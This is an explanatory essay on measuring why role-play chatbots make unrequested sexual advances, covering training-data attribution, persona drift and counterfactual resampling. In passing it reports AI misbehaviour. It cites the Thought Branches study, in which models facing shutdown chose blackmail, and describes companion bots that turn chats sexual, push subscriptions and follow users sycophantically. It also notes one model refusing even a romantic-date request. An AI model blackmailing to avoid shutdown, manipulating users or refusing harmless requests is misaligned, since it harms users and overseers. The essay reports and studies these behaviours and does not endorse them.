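Models don't always reproduce what is in their training data, although AI Dungeon might suggest that they do. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) provides a strong counterexample. Hamilton and Mimno asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story. They gave each model five phrasings of the request, 1,000 times each, and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3 percent of them. Half the stories had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias.

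The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its model OLMo 3, so they then searched every stage of it for the source. Per million words, the name Elias occurs 2.7 times in a collection of contemporary novels, 4 times in the fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data, 52.7 times in the stories from its post-training, and about 2,400 times in the 20,000 generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or 3.8 percent, contained any of the 11 words.

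The share grew in the later stages of training, from 3.0 percent in the sample conversations to 8.0 percent in the preference pairs (counting only the preferred replies) and 10.9 percent in the final stage of reinforcement learning, where an algorithm rewards the model for good replies. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small amount of data can have a disproportionate influence when a powerful training method amplifies it.

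Adult content followed the reverse pattern. The researchers read through the post-training stories and found that those on several common topics often included crude humour and adult material, but they say OLMo 3 doesn't typically produce such material. They speculate that preference training may steer models towards the safest stories in the data, away from adult content and copyrighted characters, and leave this for others to test.

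The mathematics of preference training makes both results less surprising. In the usual formulation, training looks for the model that earns the highest reward without moving too far from the model it started as. The solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the model before preference training, π is the model after it, r is the reward for giving reply y in context x, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The odds of one kind of reply against another therefore change by a factor of exp(Δr / β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards.

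Suppose an advance has a 2 percent chance before preference training, and β is 0.1. If graders give advances a reward 0.3 higher than other replies, the odds rise by a factor of about 20 and the chance becomes 29 percent. If they give a reward 0.3 lower, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Real training stops short of the exact solution, but a slight, consistent preference for or against advances can still outweigh a great deal of pretraining text.

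That may help explain why AI Dungeon differed from OLMo 3. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 hadn't been through preference training, so there was less to stop material in their training data from appearing in their output.

A user can't show that a model has a sexual prior by finding erotica in its training data, nor can a developer rule one out by finding that only 1 percent of the fine-tuning stories turn sexual. Either of them would need to measure what the model does.

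Several limits affect how far Hamilton and Mimno's study applies to role-play. Their prompts gave the models almost no direction, whereas a role-play prompt with a devoted rival and a clasped hand gives quite a lot, so adult material that doesn't appear after "write a story" might appear in role-play. They report no figures for how much adult content was in the training data or in OLMo 3's stories. They also didn't retrain OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories, so their claim that it learned the lighthouse pattern from those stories rests on ruling out other sources. They had no training data to search for the other three models, whose favourite names differ.

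### Tracing one reply to its training examples

Searching for words can't show which texts made a particular reply more likely. Researchers call that problem training data attribution. The quantity they would like to know for a training example z and a reply y is

influence(z) = log P(y | training with z) − log P(y | training without z).

Directly measuring how much each training example influenced a reply would mean retraining the model without each one in turn, which takes too much computation for a large model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still describes tracing replies to training data as a fundamental open problem. Its method adjusts the model slightly to make the reply more likely, and also slightly to make it less likely, then measures which training texts the model predicts better or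 worse. Texts with large changes are likely influences. The method did better than earlier ones on models with known training datasets, and it requires access to those datasets.

Some systems use an easier method, which is to retrieve the training passages most similar in meaning to the reply. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes such a tool and states that it doesn't estimate the effect of removing a passage. The tool would return love scenes on ships for the advance at turn 13, even if the model would have written the same advance without training on them.

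Attribution is harder still after several stages of training. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a small model during reinforcement learning and tested whether attribution methods could find the known cause. Ranking training steps by how much they changed the model's weights, without reference to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. On two of three training runs, this ranking matched or beat the best behaviour-specific method. The results for individual examples also changed from run to run. One such analysis is therefore not enough for an expert to name the training text behind a sexual reply.

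Developers can do better, because they can change the data and train again. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigates why a model complied with harmful requests after preference training. The highest-ranked training pairs wrongly marked the reply that complied as better than the refusal. Swapping the labels on 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 78 percent. Twenty language models had written the replies in the dataset, and some supplied far more than their share of the suspect pairs.

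A developer could investigate turn 13 in the same way, by looking for pairs in which graders preferred a reply that turned a friendly scene sexual. If reversing those pairs made sexual advances much rarer across many innocent stories, that would be strong evidence that the prior came from those preferences. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) proposes a related repair that finds the preference data behind unsatisfactory replies and removes its effect from the reward model, the program that scores replies during training.

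### Tuning for engagement

A companion app earns money when people keep talking and subscribe. If its developer rewarded replies that kept users in the conversation, and flirtation kept some of them there, the formula for preference training would turn even a small advantage for flirtatious replies into a strong tendency toward romance. This could happen without anyone at the company deciding that the characters should make advances.

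There is better evidence that companies have the incentive than that they act on it in training. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found messages that claim closeness with the user from the start, and argues that erotic content can increase engagement. In the Replika reviews that *AI-induced sexual harassment* analysed, 93 users (11.6 percent) complained that the chatbot had started a romantic or sexual conversation and then asked them to subscribe to continue it.

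Those complaints fit engagement tuning, but they also fit a hidden instruction to flirt, a scripted message that no model wrote, or a model that already tended toward romance combined with a paywall placed where it would make money. To separate these explanations, an investigator could run the same model without the platform's instructions. If the advances stopped, the instructions were probably responsible. If they continued, the investigator could check the training records to see what the company rewarded and whether advances became more common afterward.

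### What closed data prevents

Outsiders could search AI Dungeon's fine-tuning data only because Latitude had left an old copy in a public repository, and they could search OLMo 3's only because the Allen Institute publishes it. For most commercial role-play products, a user can't search the data, compare the model with its earlier versions, or retrain it without the suspect texts. The user can still use tracers, but only when the model happens to produce a rare name and the user can find its source.

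Even the company running the product may not know whether the training data supplied the content. Latitude could clean its own 93 stories but had no control over OpenAI's pretraining data, and a platform that rents a model today may be in the same position. The company that trained the model can also lack records. *DebugLM* (2026) notes that training loses the explicit link between a model's weights and its data sources, and that later attempts to recover the link become unstable when training has several stages. It proposes teaching models during training to report where their data came from, which could help with future models but not with those already in use.

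Anyone with access to the model can still run a hundred role-plays of an innocent sea voyage and count how many turn sexual. If many do, the developer is the one who can find out why.

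## Checking whether the model changed over a long conversation

Running a hundred role-plays of an innocent sea voyage would show how often a model turns such stories sexual, but not whether the risk grows as a story gets longer. Some users keep one role-play going for weeks, and if the model introduces a sexual advance in the third week, they may well conclude that it has changed. A developer that tests only short conversations would miss a risk that grows over time. But the risk may have been the same at every turn, with the longer story giving an advance more chances to appear.

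### Why a late advance doesn't show drift

Suppose every reply in a sea voyage has a 2 percent chance of containing an advance, and this never changes. The chance of at least one advance in 40 replies is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55.

More than half of such voyages would turn sexual, and about half would get past reply 34 before it happened.

Drift would show up instead as a rise in the rate per reply:

rate at reply t = (voyages whose first advance comes at reply t) / (voyages with no advance before reply t).

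The denominator matters because the number of voyages without an advance keeps shrinking. If the rate is a steady 2 percent per reply, about 20 of 1,000 voyages have their first advance at reply 1 and only about 9 at reply 40. But only about 455 voyages have had no advance before reply 40, and 9 out of 455 is still 2 percent.

Here is that steady model beside an invented one whose rate climbs evenly from 0.1 percent at the first reply to 3.9 percent at the fortieth:

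| Chance of a first advance | Steady rate | Climbing rate |
|---|---|---|
| In replies 1 to 10 | 18% | 5% |
| In replies 31 to 40, if there was none before | 18% | 30% |
| In all 40 replies | 55% | 55% |

The totals are the same, so an investigator who counts only how many voyages turned sexual can't tell the two models apart.

Averaging over different kinds of story can also mislead. Suppose each reply has a steady 5 percent chance of turning the story sexual in half of all setups, and a steady 0.5 percent chance in the other half. The average starts at 2.75 percent. By reply 40, most of the riskier stories have already turned sexual and are no longer counted, so the average for the rest is about 1.1 percent, although the risk in each story never changed. A fall like this could hide real drift. The average could also rise without any drift if users who dislike romance give up early, leaving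 mostly stories by users who write more romance. The investigator should therefore compare early and late replies within the same setup.

### How a growing conversation could change the replies

The model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, so drift has to come from the growing context. One proposed explanation is that early instructions lose influence. When the model chooses each new token, a process called attention gives every earlier token a weight. These weights add up to 1, so the average weight per token falls as the text grows. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token instruction would get 20 percent of it in a 1,000-token context and 2 percent in a 10,000-token context.

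*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a small Llama 2 model's attention went to the opening instruction. That share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The researchers also had two copies of a larger Llama 2 model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as to reply only in French. Each round, they tested whether one copy still followed its instruction by asking it a question. Across 200 conversations, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own instruction over the eight rounds and began to follow its partner's.

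Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that attention and obedience declined at the same time. They got somewhat better results by artificially increasing attention to the instruction, which supports the explanation without proving it. In the mapmakers story, both the user's request for an adventure and the creator's word "devoted" come near the start, so both could lose influence. A model that adopts its partner's manner could also become more affectionate because the user's character is affectionate.

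Another mechanism is the model's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies, which may be why the mapmaker repeated her advance at turn 16. A single flirtatious line could have a similar effect. Suppose each reply has a 5 percent chance of containing the first flirtatious line, and the chance of an advance is 1 percent per reply before that line and 10 percent after it. Averaged over many voyages, the chance of an advance rises gradually, from 1 percent at the first reply to about 5 percent at the thirteenth and 9 percent at the fortieth. In any one voyage, however, it jumps once from 1 to 10 percent and stays there. An investigator with a transcript should therefore look for the line where the tone changed and check who wrote it.

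Models may also follow what they take to be the user's wishes. Researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy, and generally trace it to preference training. A sycophantic model could mistake a warm thank-you for a wish for romance, respond romantically, and then take the user's polite answer as approval. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after the user had done so. Many of those users presumably wanted that response, so the figure measures how strongly chatbots follow a user's romantic lead rather than how often they introduce romance unprompted.

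*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for unhealthy attachment to chatbots, has a similar limit. In its tests, an AI system plays the user, with instructions to keep escalating even after the chatbot objects. A model that gives in has failed to hold a boundary, but it might never make an advance to a user who talks only about charts.

Finally, conversations may settle into patterns that depend more on the model than on the subject. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They represented each reply's meaning and style as a list of numbers and measured the distances between replies. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations moved towards a meaning and style typical of that model, whatever the topic. This still happened when the researchers removed the instructions to argue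 for or against.

When different models debated, their final replies were on average 24 percent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The influence was often uneven. On average, Claude Haiku moved 27 percent of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 percent. Some models prompted flattery from their partners. By analogy, a role-play model that is easily influenced might take its tone from the user, while another might steer an adventure towards the kind of scene it tends to write.

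The experiment included no human users or fiction, so it can't show whether sexual role-play is such a pattern. It also gives a reason to doubt that tendencies always grow, because when the models had no side to argue, their opinions settled at different levels instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

### Characters that fade towards the model's default

The best evidence on assigned characters comes from Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*. They gave seven models eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user either interviewed the character or asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers then cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first message to the full length, and asked the same test questions at each.

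In both kinds of conversation, the models' knowledge, style and personality moved away from the assigned character and towards their behaviour with no character. Refusals of unsafe requests also rose towards each model's usual level. Playing Lestat, one Gemma model answered a question about causing pain with no prior conversation but refused it after 102 rounds. Even the longest conversations took up less than three-quarters of the available context, so running out of context doesn't explain the change.

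The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance and ran each set in two shuffled orders. The simulated user couldn't become more romantic or hostile in response to the model, so user escalation can't explain the change. The characters lasted better in interviews than in practical tasks, and better with larger models than with smaller ones, though they faded even with the larger models. Role-play with a large model may therefore drift less than the practical conversations in this study did.

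Newer models drift too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. The models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. Four AI judges scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 without seeing the instructions. When the researchers didn't intervene, the average score fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 at the end, so the student had lost most of the assigned symptoms.

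The researchers then tried adding reminders during the conversation. Repeating the full character description slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 percent, and a short instruction to remember the character slowed it by 22 to 27 percent. In the most successful version, another model compared recent replies with earlier ones and wrote a correction for the behaviour that had changed. This slowed the decline by 87 percent, but none of the methods stopped it completely.

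When a role-play turns sexual without the user asking, it matters which text the platform repeats. Repeating the mapmaker's description would also repeat the word "devoted", which might be part of the problem. Repeating the user's request for an adventure would be more useful, and a correction aimed at romance might work even better, though Leins and colleagues didn't test either on sexual content.

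Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' departures from their goals settled at a stable level in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, and that reminders lowered that level. In Leins and colleagues' study, however, the student was still losing symptoms at turn 28. The results may differ because customers keep mentioning what they want, while the student's friend never repeated the character description. In an adventure, a user who keeps mentioning reefs and sails may limit drift somewhat in the same way.

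### Drift has no fixed direction

If a character fades towards the model's default, the effect on sexual content depends on that default. A simple way to picture this is

rate at reply t = w(t) × r(character) + (1 − w(t)) × r(default),

where r is the chance of an advance and w is how much influence the character still has. Suppose the mapmaker as written has a 3 percent chance of making an advance in each reply, and by reply 40 her description has only 40 percent of its original influence. If the default is a cautious assistant with a rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of an advance falls from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. If the default is a companion tuned for romance, with a rate of 8 percent, it rises to 6 percent. The same amount of fading makes one mapmaker more reserved and the other more forward.

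Models differ widely in how they handle romantic and sexual content by default. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025) put 20 romantic and sexual requests to several models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all of them, even one about planning a romantic date, while other models wrote detailed romantic scenes. In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, 22.1 percent of the Replika reviews were complaints about persistent sexual behaviour that disregarded the user's discomfort, which suggests that Replika leaned towards sexual content by default.

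The other mechanisms can also raise or lower the risk. A flirtatious line that leads to more flirtation raises it, while a user's repeated interest in navigation could lower it. If a user's request for no romance loses influence, the risk rises only if something else, such as the character description or the model's prior, favours romance. A user who shows that the model drifts, or a developer who shows that its characters become more cautious in general tests, therefore still needs evidence about sexual content in the product concerned.

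### What researchers have measured about romance and length

No published study appears to have directly measured how the chance of an unrequested sexual message from the model changes over a conversation. Studies of how models lose their assigned character over time measure personality, style and refusals. Research on complaints about sexual content relies mostly on reviews and forum posts, which rarely record the turn at which the content appeared.

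Moore and colleagues come closest to checking this, with 391,562 messages from 4,761 real conversations. Messages expressing romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. They suggest that safeguards may weaken as conversations go on, but also that romance may keep people talking. Their data show a link consistent with the second explanation. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long, allowing for how far along it already was.

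That link alone could make long conversations look as if they had drifted. Suppose one conversation in ten is romantic from the first message, and 60 percent of the romantic conversations and 20 percent of the others go past 100 messages. Romantic conversations would then make up a quarter of the long ones, even though no conversation changed. Moore and colleagues' figures also can't provide a normal rate for role-play, because they counted declarations of romantic interest, not sexual advances, and because people harmed by chatbots may not be typical users.

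### Measuring the change inside the network

Researchers who have a model's weights can also look for drift in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, such as a bard or a consultant. For each model, they subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the default Assistant. The difference is a direction, v, in the model's activations. The dot product ⟨h, v⟩ gives the position of a reply with average activation h along this direction, and a higher value means the model is closer to its default.

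The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another AI model as the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The writing conversations were requests for help with a text, so they don't show that a model stays close to the Assistant while playing a character. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from it.

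The model's position on the axis depended more on what the user had just written than on where the model had been a turn earlier, which is the most useful result for disputes about who caused a change. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, ordinary requests for explanations brought the model back to its usual range, and it then refused half the time when asked for help that it would probably have given before those requests.

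The rate of romantic or sexual content may rise over a conversation simply because the user's messages change. If the user writes about charts at turn 4, a compliment at turn 20 and a shared cabin at turn 38, the model's replies will become more romantic even if its tendencies stay the same. But the user is also responding to the model. The compliment at turn 20 might answer a flirtatious line at turn 19, in which case the model helped produce the cue that later seems to excuse its behavior.

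Lu and colleagues also showed that the internal shift affects what the model writes. When they replayed several conversations with the same user messages but kept the activations from moving too far from the Assistant, the model gave safer replies. On separate prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the method cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without reducing the models' general abilities.

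But this axis is a poor test for sexual drift because it measures how far the model is from the Assistant, not what kind of character it is playing. In one test, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A mapmaker character could be just as far from the Assistant when describing a reef as when making a sexual advance. To track sexual content, a developer could build another direction by comparing the activations for sexual and non-sexual replies by the same characters, then check that it predicts what the model writes. Users of closed products can't do this because they can't access the activations. The models in this study were also much less capable than the leading ones.

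### Separating drift from the user's turns

An investigator can remove the user's influence by writing the user's messages beforehand, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did. For the sea voyage, this might mean 40 neutral messages about rations, sails and weather, in a different order each time. If advances become more common in later replies, the user's escalation can't be the reason. But scripted messages don't respond to the story, which soon becomes incoherent, so the investigator should also run the role-play with a simulated user who responds but never introduces romance.

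For a disputed transcript, the investigator can cut the story off at several points and add the same message each time, such as a request to find the reef on the chart. Generating many replies at each point shows how often the model produces unrequested sexual content after a short history and after a long one. Small rises take many replies to detect. The investigator needs roughly 1,100 replies at each point for an 80 percent chance of telling a 2 percent rate from a 4 percent rate, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a rise from 2 to 20 percent takes only about 50 replies at each point.

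A rise that survives these checks would show drift, but training could still be the cause. A model that has learned from novels that rivals become lovers late in the story may become more likely to make advances as the voyage goes on, even if it still follows its early instructions. Its prior would then include when advances tend to happen, and repeating the instructions might not be enough to correct that.

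During a role-play that lasts for weeks, the company may also replace the model or adjust a filter between sessions, and the user will see only that the character behaves differently. One user quoted in *Technically Love* asked whether the company had strengthened the filter that month, and others described a drop in sexual responsiveness as a change in their companion's personality. The investigator should therefore ask the platform for its version history before looking for drift.

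Drift has little time to develop in the mapmakers' story. The advance at turn 13 comes in only the model's sixth reply, and although Li and colleagues saw the effect of instructions weaken within eight rounds, they tested much older models. To find out whether the risk had grown before the clasped hand, the investigator would have to cut the story off at two points, after turn 3 and after turn 11, add the same question about the reef to each version, and compare the replies.

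## Re-running the conversation with parts changed

To test whether the clasped hand at turn 12 caused the advance at turn 13, an investigator can remove that detail and run the model again, but one innocent reply isn't enough to show that the hand was the cause. Suppose the model had a 32 percent chance of writing an advance at that point. Then 68 percent of reruns would be innocent even if the investigator changed nothing. People investigate only the conversations that went wrong, so a single rerun will often look like an improvement whatever they change.

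The remedy is to generate many fresh replies from the same point, a method called resampling. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The models played an office assistant facing shutdown. The researchers took cases in which the model had chosen blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence of its reasoning. Removing sentences that declared the assistant's own survival came first barely changed what the models did, even though those sentences looked like an obvious motive. The clasped hand, the most suggestive passage before turn 13, may have had just as little effect.

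### Setting up the test

The investigator first preserves everything the model received at turn 13, in the original order: the hidden instructions, the character description, any stored memory and the first twelve turns. They also record the exact model version and the sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero it picks the most likely token every time, so 200 replies would be nearly identical and the investigator would learn little about a product that runs at a higher temperature.

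The investigator then defines a sexual turn before anyone reads the new replies, so that no one can adjust the definition to favor one side. In the mapmakers case, a reply might count if the model's character proposes sex, touches her rival sexually or expresses sexual desire for her. A held hand, a compliment or a blush wouldn't count. This definition depends on what a reply contains, whatever its exact words. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) argues that causal questions about prompts usually concern such properties of the text and seldom individual tokens. The choice of property can change the result. For example, the hand in the original conversation might make affectionate replies much more common but sexual ones only slightly more common.

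Next, the investigator generates a batch of replies from the original context, changes one thing, and generates another batch of the same size. They shuffle the batches together and give them to scorers who don't know which version produced which reply. A reply that mentions the clasped hand shows which version it came from, so the investigator should black out such phrases where the reply still makes sense without them.

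Developers already do something similar on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off real ChatGPT conversations after one of the user's messages and had a different model write the next reply. An automated grader with fixed instructions then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI has started using the method in its safety reviews, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

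Their results give some reason for caution about sexual content. For prohibited content of all kinds, the method correctly predicted whether a new model would produce more or less of it in 20 of 27 comparisons. For sexual content it was wrong for all three releases. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, it predicted a fall from 56 to 38 cases per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 53 to 89. (The category covers sexual content that OpenAI prohibits, whether or not the user asked for it.)

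Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its own release. The rates should have matched those in the replies users had received, but some were far off. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product. A platform that re-runs turn 13 should do the same check on a batch of its own logged conversations, because the altered reruns can't be trusted if unaltered ones don't reproduce the logged rates.

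### Changing the hand and the model

Suppose the investigator replaces one detail at turn 12. Instead of taking her rival's hand, the user's mapmaker passes her a dry chart, and still thanks her warmly. The investigator also runs both versions on a comparison model, which receives exactly the same context. With 200 replies in each cell, the invented results are:

| | Clasped hand | Dry chart |
|---|---|---|
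| Platform's model | 64 advances (32%) | 50 advances (25%) |
| Comparison model | 10 advances (5%) | 2 advances (1%) |

One way to express a factor's causal share is the excess fraction, which is the proportion of the original rate that disappears when the investigator changes that factor:

excess fraction = (rate with the factor − rate without it) / rate with the factor.

For the hand this is (0.32 − 0.25) / 0.32, or 22 percent. For the platform's model it is (0.32 − 0.05) / 0.32, or 84 percent. Together they come to 106 percent, and a total above 100 percent is possible here.

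To see why, start from the bottom right of the table and build up to the original 32 percent:

- 1 point occurs with the comparison model and the dry chart.
- 4 points come from adding the hand alone (from 1 to 5 percent).
- 24 points come from switching to the platform's model alone (from 1 to 25 percent).
- 3 further points appear only when the hand and the platform's model are both present.

Removing the hand eliminates 7 points (4 + 3), and replacing the model eliminates 27 (24 + 3). The two effects add up to 34 points out of 32 because both excess fractions include the 3 points that require the two factors together. Neither fraction includes the 1 point that occurs without either factor.

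Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate what fraction of a disease is due to each of several exposures. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that these fractions can total more than 100 percent. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which they do not add up even though nobody had both exposures.

So subtracting one share from 100 doesn't give the other. A user can't cite the hand's 22 percent to assign the remaining 78 percent to the model, and a platform can't cite the model's 84 percent to assign the rest to the user. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar mistake about breast cancer, where people inferred from a figure of about 25 percent for the major risk factors that the other 75 percent was unexplained.

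### Dividing the shared points

If the parties want shares that add up to the total effect, they can use a Shapley split, a game theory method for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be introduced.

Two factors can be introduced in only two orders. Introducing the hand before the platform's model adds 4 points, and introducing it afterwards adds 7, so the hand's share is (4 + 7) / 2 = 5.5 points. The model adds 27 points if the hand is already there and 24 if it isn't, so its share is 25.5 points. The shares total 31 points, which is the difference between the original 32 percent and the 1 percent with neither factor. The hand accounts for 18 percent of that difference and the model for 82 percent.

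The method reaches these figures by dividing the 3 shared points equally. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the replies shows that the hand contributed half of those points, since none of them would exist without both factors. The method also becomes laborious with many factors. Each added factor doubles the number of cells, because it can be present or absent. Adding the creator's word "devoted" brings the table to eight cells, and ten factors need 1,024. At 200 replies per cell, that is over 200,000 replies to score.

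### How many replies are enough

With 200 replies per cell, chance alone can move each rate by several points. The standard error of the hand's effect is

√(0.32 × 0.68 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.045.

The 95 percent interval around the 7-point estimate runs from about −2 to 16 points, so the hand could have made no difference or could have accounted for half of the advances. The 3 shared points are even less certain, with an interval of about −6 to 12.

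The model's effect is much clearer. It is 27 points, with an interval of about 20 to 34, so 200 replies per cell are plenty to show that the platform's model makes far more advances than the comparison model in this scene.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 7-point effect of the hand, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the investigator needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.32 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.07² ≈ 650

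replies per cell. That is feasible for a platform, though scoring 2,600 replies by hand would be tedious. A user who regenerates turn 13 ten times can't hope to measure an effect this small.

More replies make the estimate more precise for this one scene only, so they can't establish a general sexual prior.

### From a rate to one reply

The user's complaint is about a single advance, and the 22 percent excess fraction may not equal the probability that the hand was necessary for it. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) define the probability of necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. They show that it equals the excess fraction under the assumptions of exogeneity and monotonicity.

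Exogeneity means that nothing else differs systematically between the cases with the cause and those without it. The rerun meets this condition because the investigator changes only the wording of turn 12. A comparison of real conversations from the platform's logs might not meet it, because users who write about clasped hands may also choose more romantic characters.

Monotonicity means that the hand never prevents an advance that would otherwise have happened. This is harder to defend. In some continuations, the hand and the thanks might complete the reconciliation, and the story might move on to the next storm. With the dry chart, the tension might remain and lead to an advance. All three of these patterns, out of 100 draws, would produce the same rates of 32 and 25 percent:

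| Advance with either version | Only with the hand | Only with the chart | With neither | Probability that the hand was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 0 | 68 | 7/32 = 22% |
| 10 | 22 | 15 | 53 | 22/32 = 69% |
| 0 | 32 | 25 | 43 | 32/32 = 100% |

Without monotonicity, the excess fraction is only a lower bound. Even if the rates are exactly right, the probability that the hand was necessary is between 22 and 100 percent. For the platform's model, measured against the comparison model, the range is 84 to 100 percent. Only the second range is narrow enough to support a conclusion about turn 13.

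Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often treated a doubling of the risk as a criterion for legal responsibility. If the risk doubles and exogeneity holds, the probability of necessity is at least 50 percent. The platform's model meets the criterion because it multiplies the rate by 6.4. The hand doesn't meet it, because it multiplies the rate by only 1.28, but this doesn't prove that the hand was probably unnecessary, as the second and third rows of the table show.

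Could the investigator avoid this uncertainty by re-running the reply with the same random draws? Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, developed a way to do so. At each step their software gives every possible token t a random number uₜ and chooses the token with the highest value of

log P(t) + uₜ.

It saves the state of the random number generator so that it can reuse the same numbers with altered text. In its example, a model names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. When the researchers change "blue" to "purple" and keep the random numbers, the model continues in the same form and mentions lavender. An ordinary rerun, with new random numbers, produces an answer with a different structure.

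A platform that had saved this state could produce one definite reply for turn 13 with the dry chart, but it wouldn't be the only correct one. Chatzi and colleagues explain that different sampling mechanisms can produce identical probabilities but different results for what would have happened in a particular case. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that token-level methods of this kind always raise the probability of the token that originally occurred, so they favour the original wording, which here includes the advance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) offers a way to infer suitable random numbers when nobody saved them, but it relies on the same kind of mechanism.

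Timing also complicates the comparison. Suppose the investigator runs each voyage to turn 31 and finds an advance in 70 percent of voyages with the hand and 68 percent of those without it. The excess fraction over the whole voyage is only 3 percent, although the hand may often have determined when the advance came. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains a relevant distinction drawn by the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins. An excess case would not have occurred during the study without the exposure. An etiologic case is any case the exposure helped cause, including one that would have occurred later anyway. *Causal models in epidemiology* points out that the usual formulas tend to undercount etiologic cases by an unknown amount. The investigator should therefore state whether a result concerns turn 13 or the whole voyage.

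### Finding the passages worth testing

In a role-play with hundreds of turns, nobody can resample every passage. Testing many passages also produces false alarms. With ten passages that have no effect, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5 percent level.

Context attribution can help narrow the choice of which parts to change. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes its goal as understanding how a model uses different parts of its context when it responds. A common method is to delete a passage and measure how far the probability of the original reply falls. This takes little compute because the software only has to score an existing reply. *TokenShapley* (2025) applies the Shapley approach to individual tokens of the context.

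Those scores concern only the exact reply, but the dispute is about whether the model would have made any advance. Suppose the advance at turn 13 begins with the mapmaker still holding her rival's hand. That sentence becomes very unlikely without turn 12, so the hand-holding gets a high score. But the model might still have made an equally sexual advance beside the compass, and resampling would count it.

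Low scores can mislead too. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four attribution methods on cybersecurity questions and other tasks, before and after training models on the information in the supplied passages. Once a model had learned the information, deleting a passage containing it might change nothing, so a relevant passage could score close to zero. On one Llama model, the methods' rankings before and after training agreed at only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. By analogy, a clasped hand could score low on a model that already leans heavily towards romance, even though it would plainly matter to a more neutral model.

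Two passages can also hide each other's effects. Continuing the invented example, suppose that deleting "devoted" alone lowers the platform's rate from 32 to 26 percent, replacing the hand alone lowers it to 25 percent, and changing both lowers it to 6 percent. Separately, the passages seem to account for 6 and 7 points, but together they account for 26, because either one is nearly enough to suggest a romance. After changing factors separately, the investigator should also change the most likely causes together.

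Some causes lie several turns back. A compliment might have prompted a flirtatious reply, which made the advance more likely. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces such chains backwards. In one test, a single round of deletion scoring found 41.6 percent of the turns where a chain began, while searching for passages with similar meanings found 59.3 percent. Working backwards improved deletion scoring on every measure. Even so, attribution is better suited to choosing what to resample than to settling the dispute.

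### Changing the model's earlier replies

The model's replies from turns 3 to 11 may already reflect the word "devoted". If the investigator deletes the word only at turn 13, the earlier replies remain in the conversation, along with some of the word's influence.

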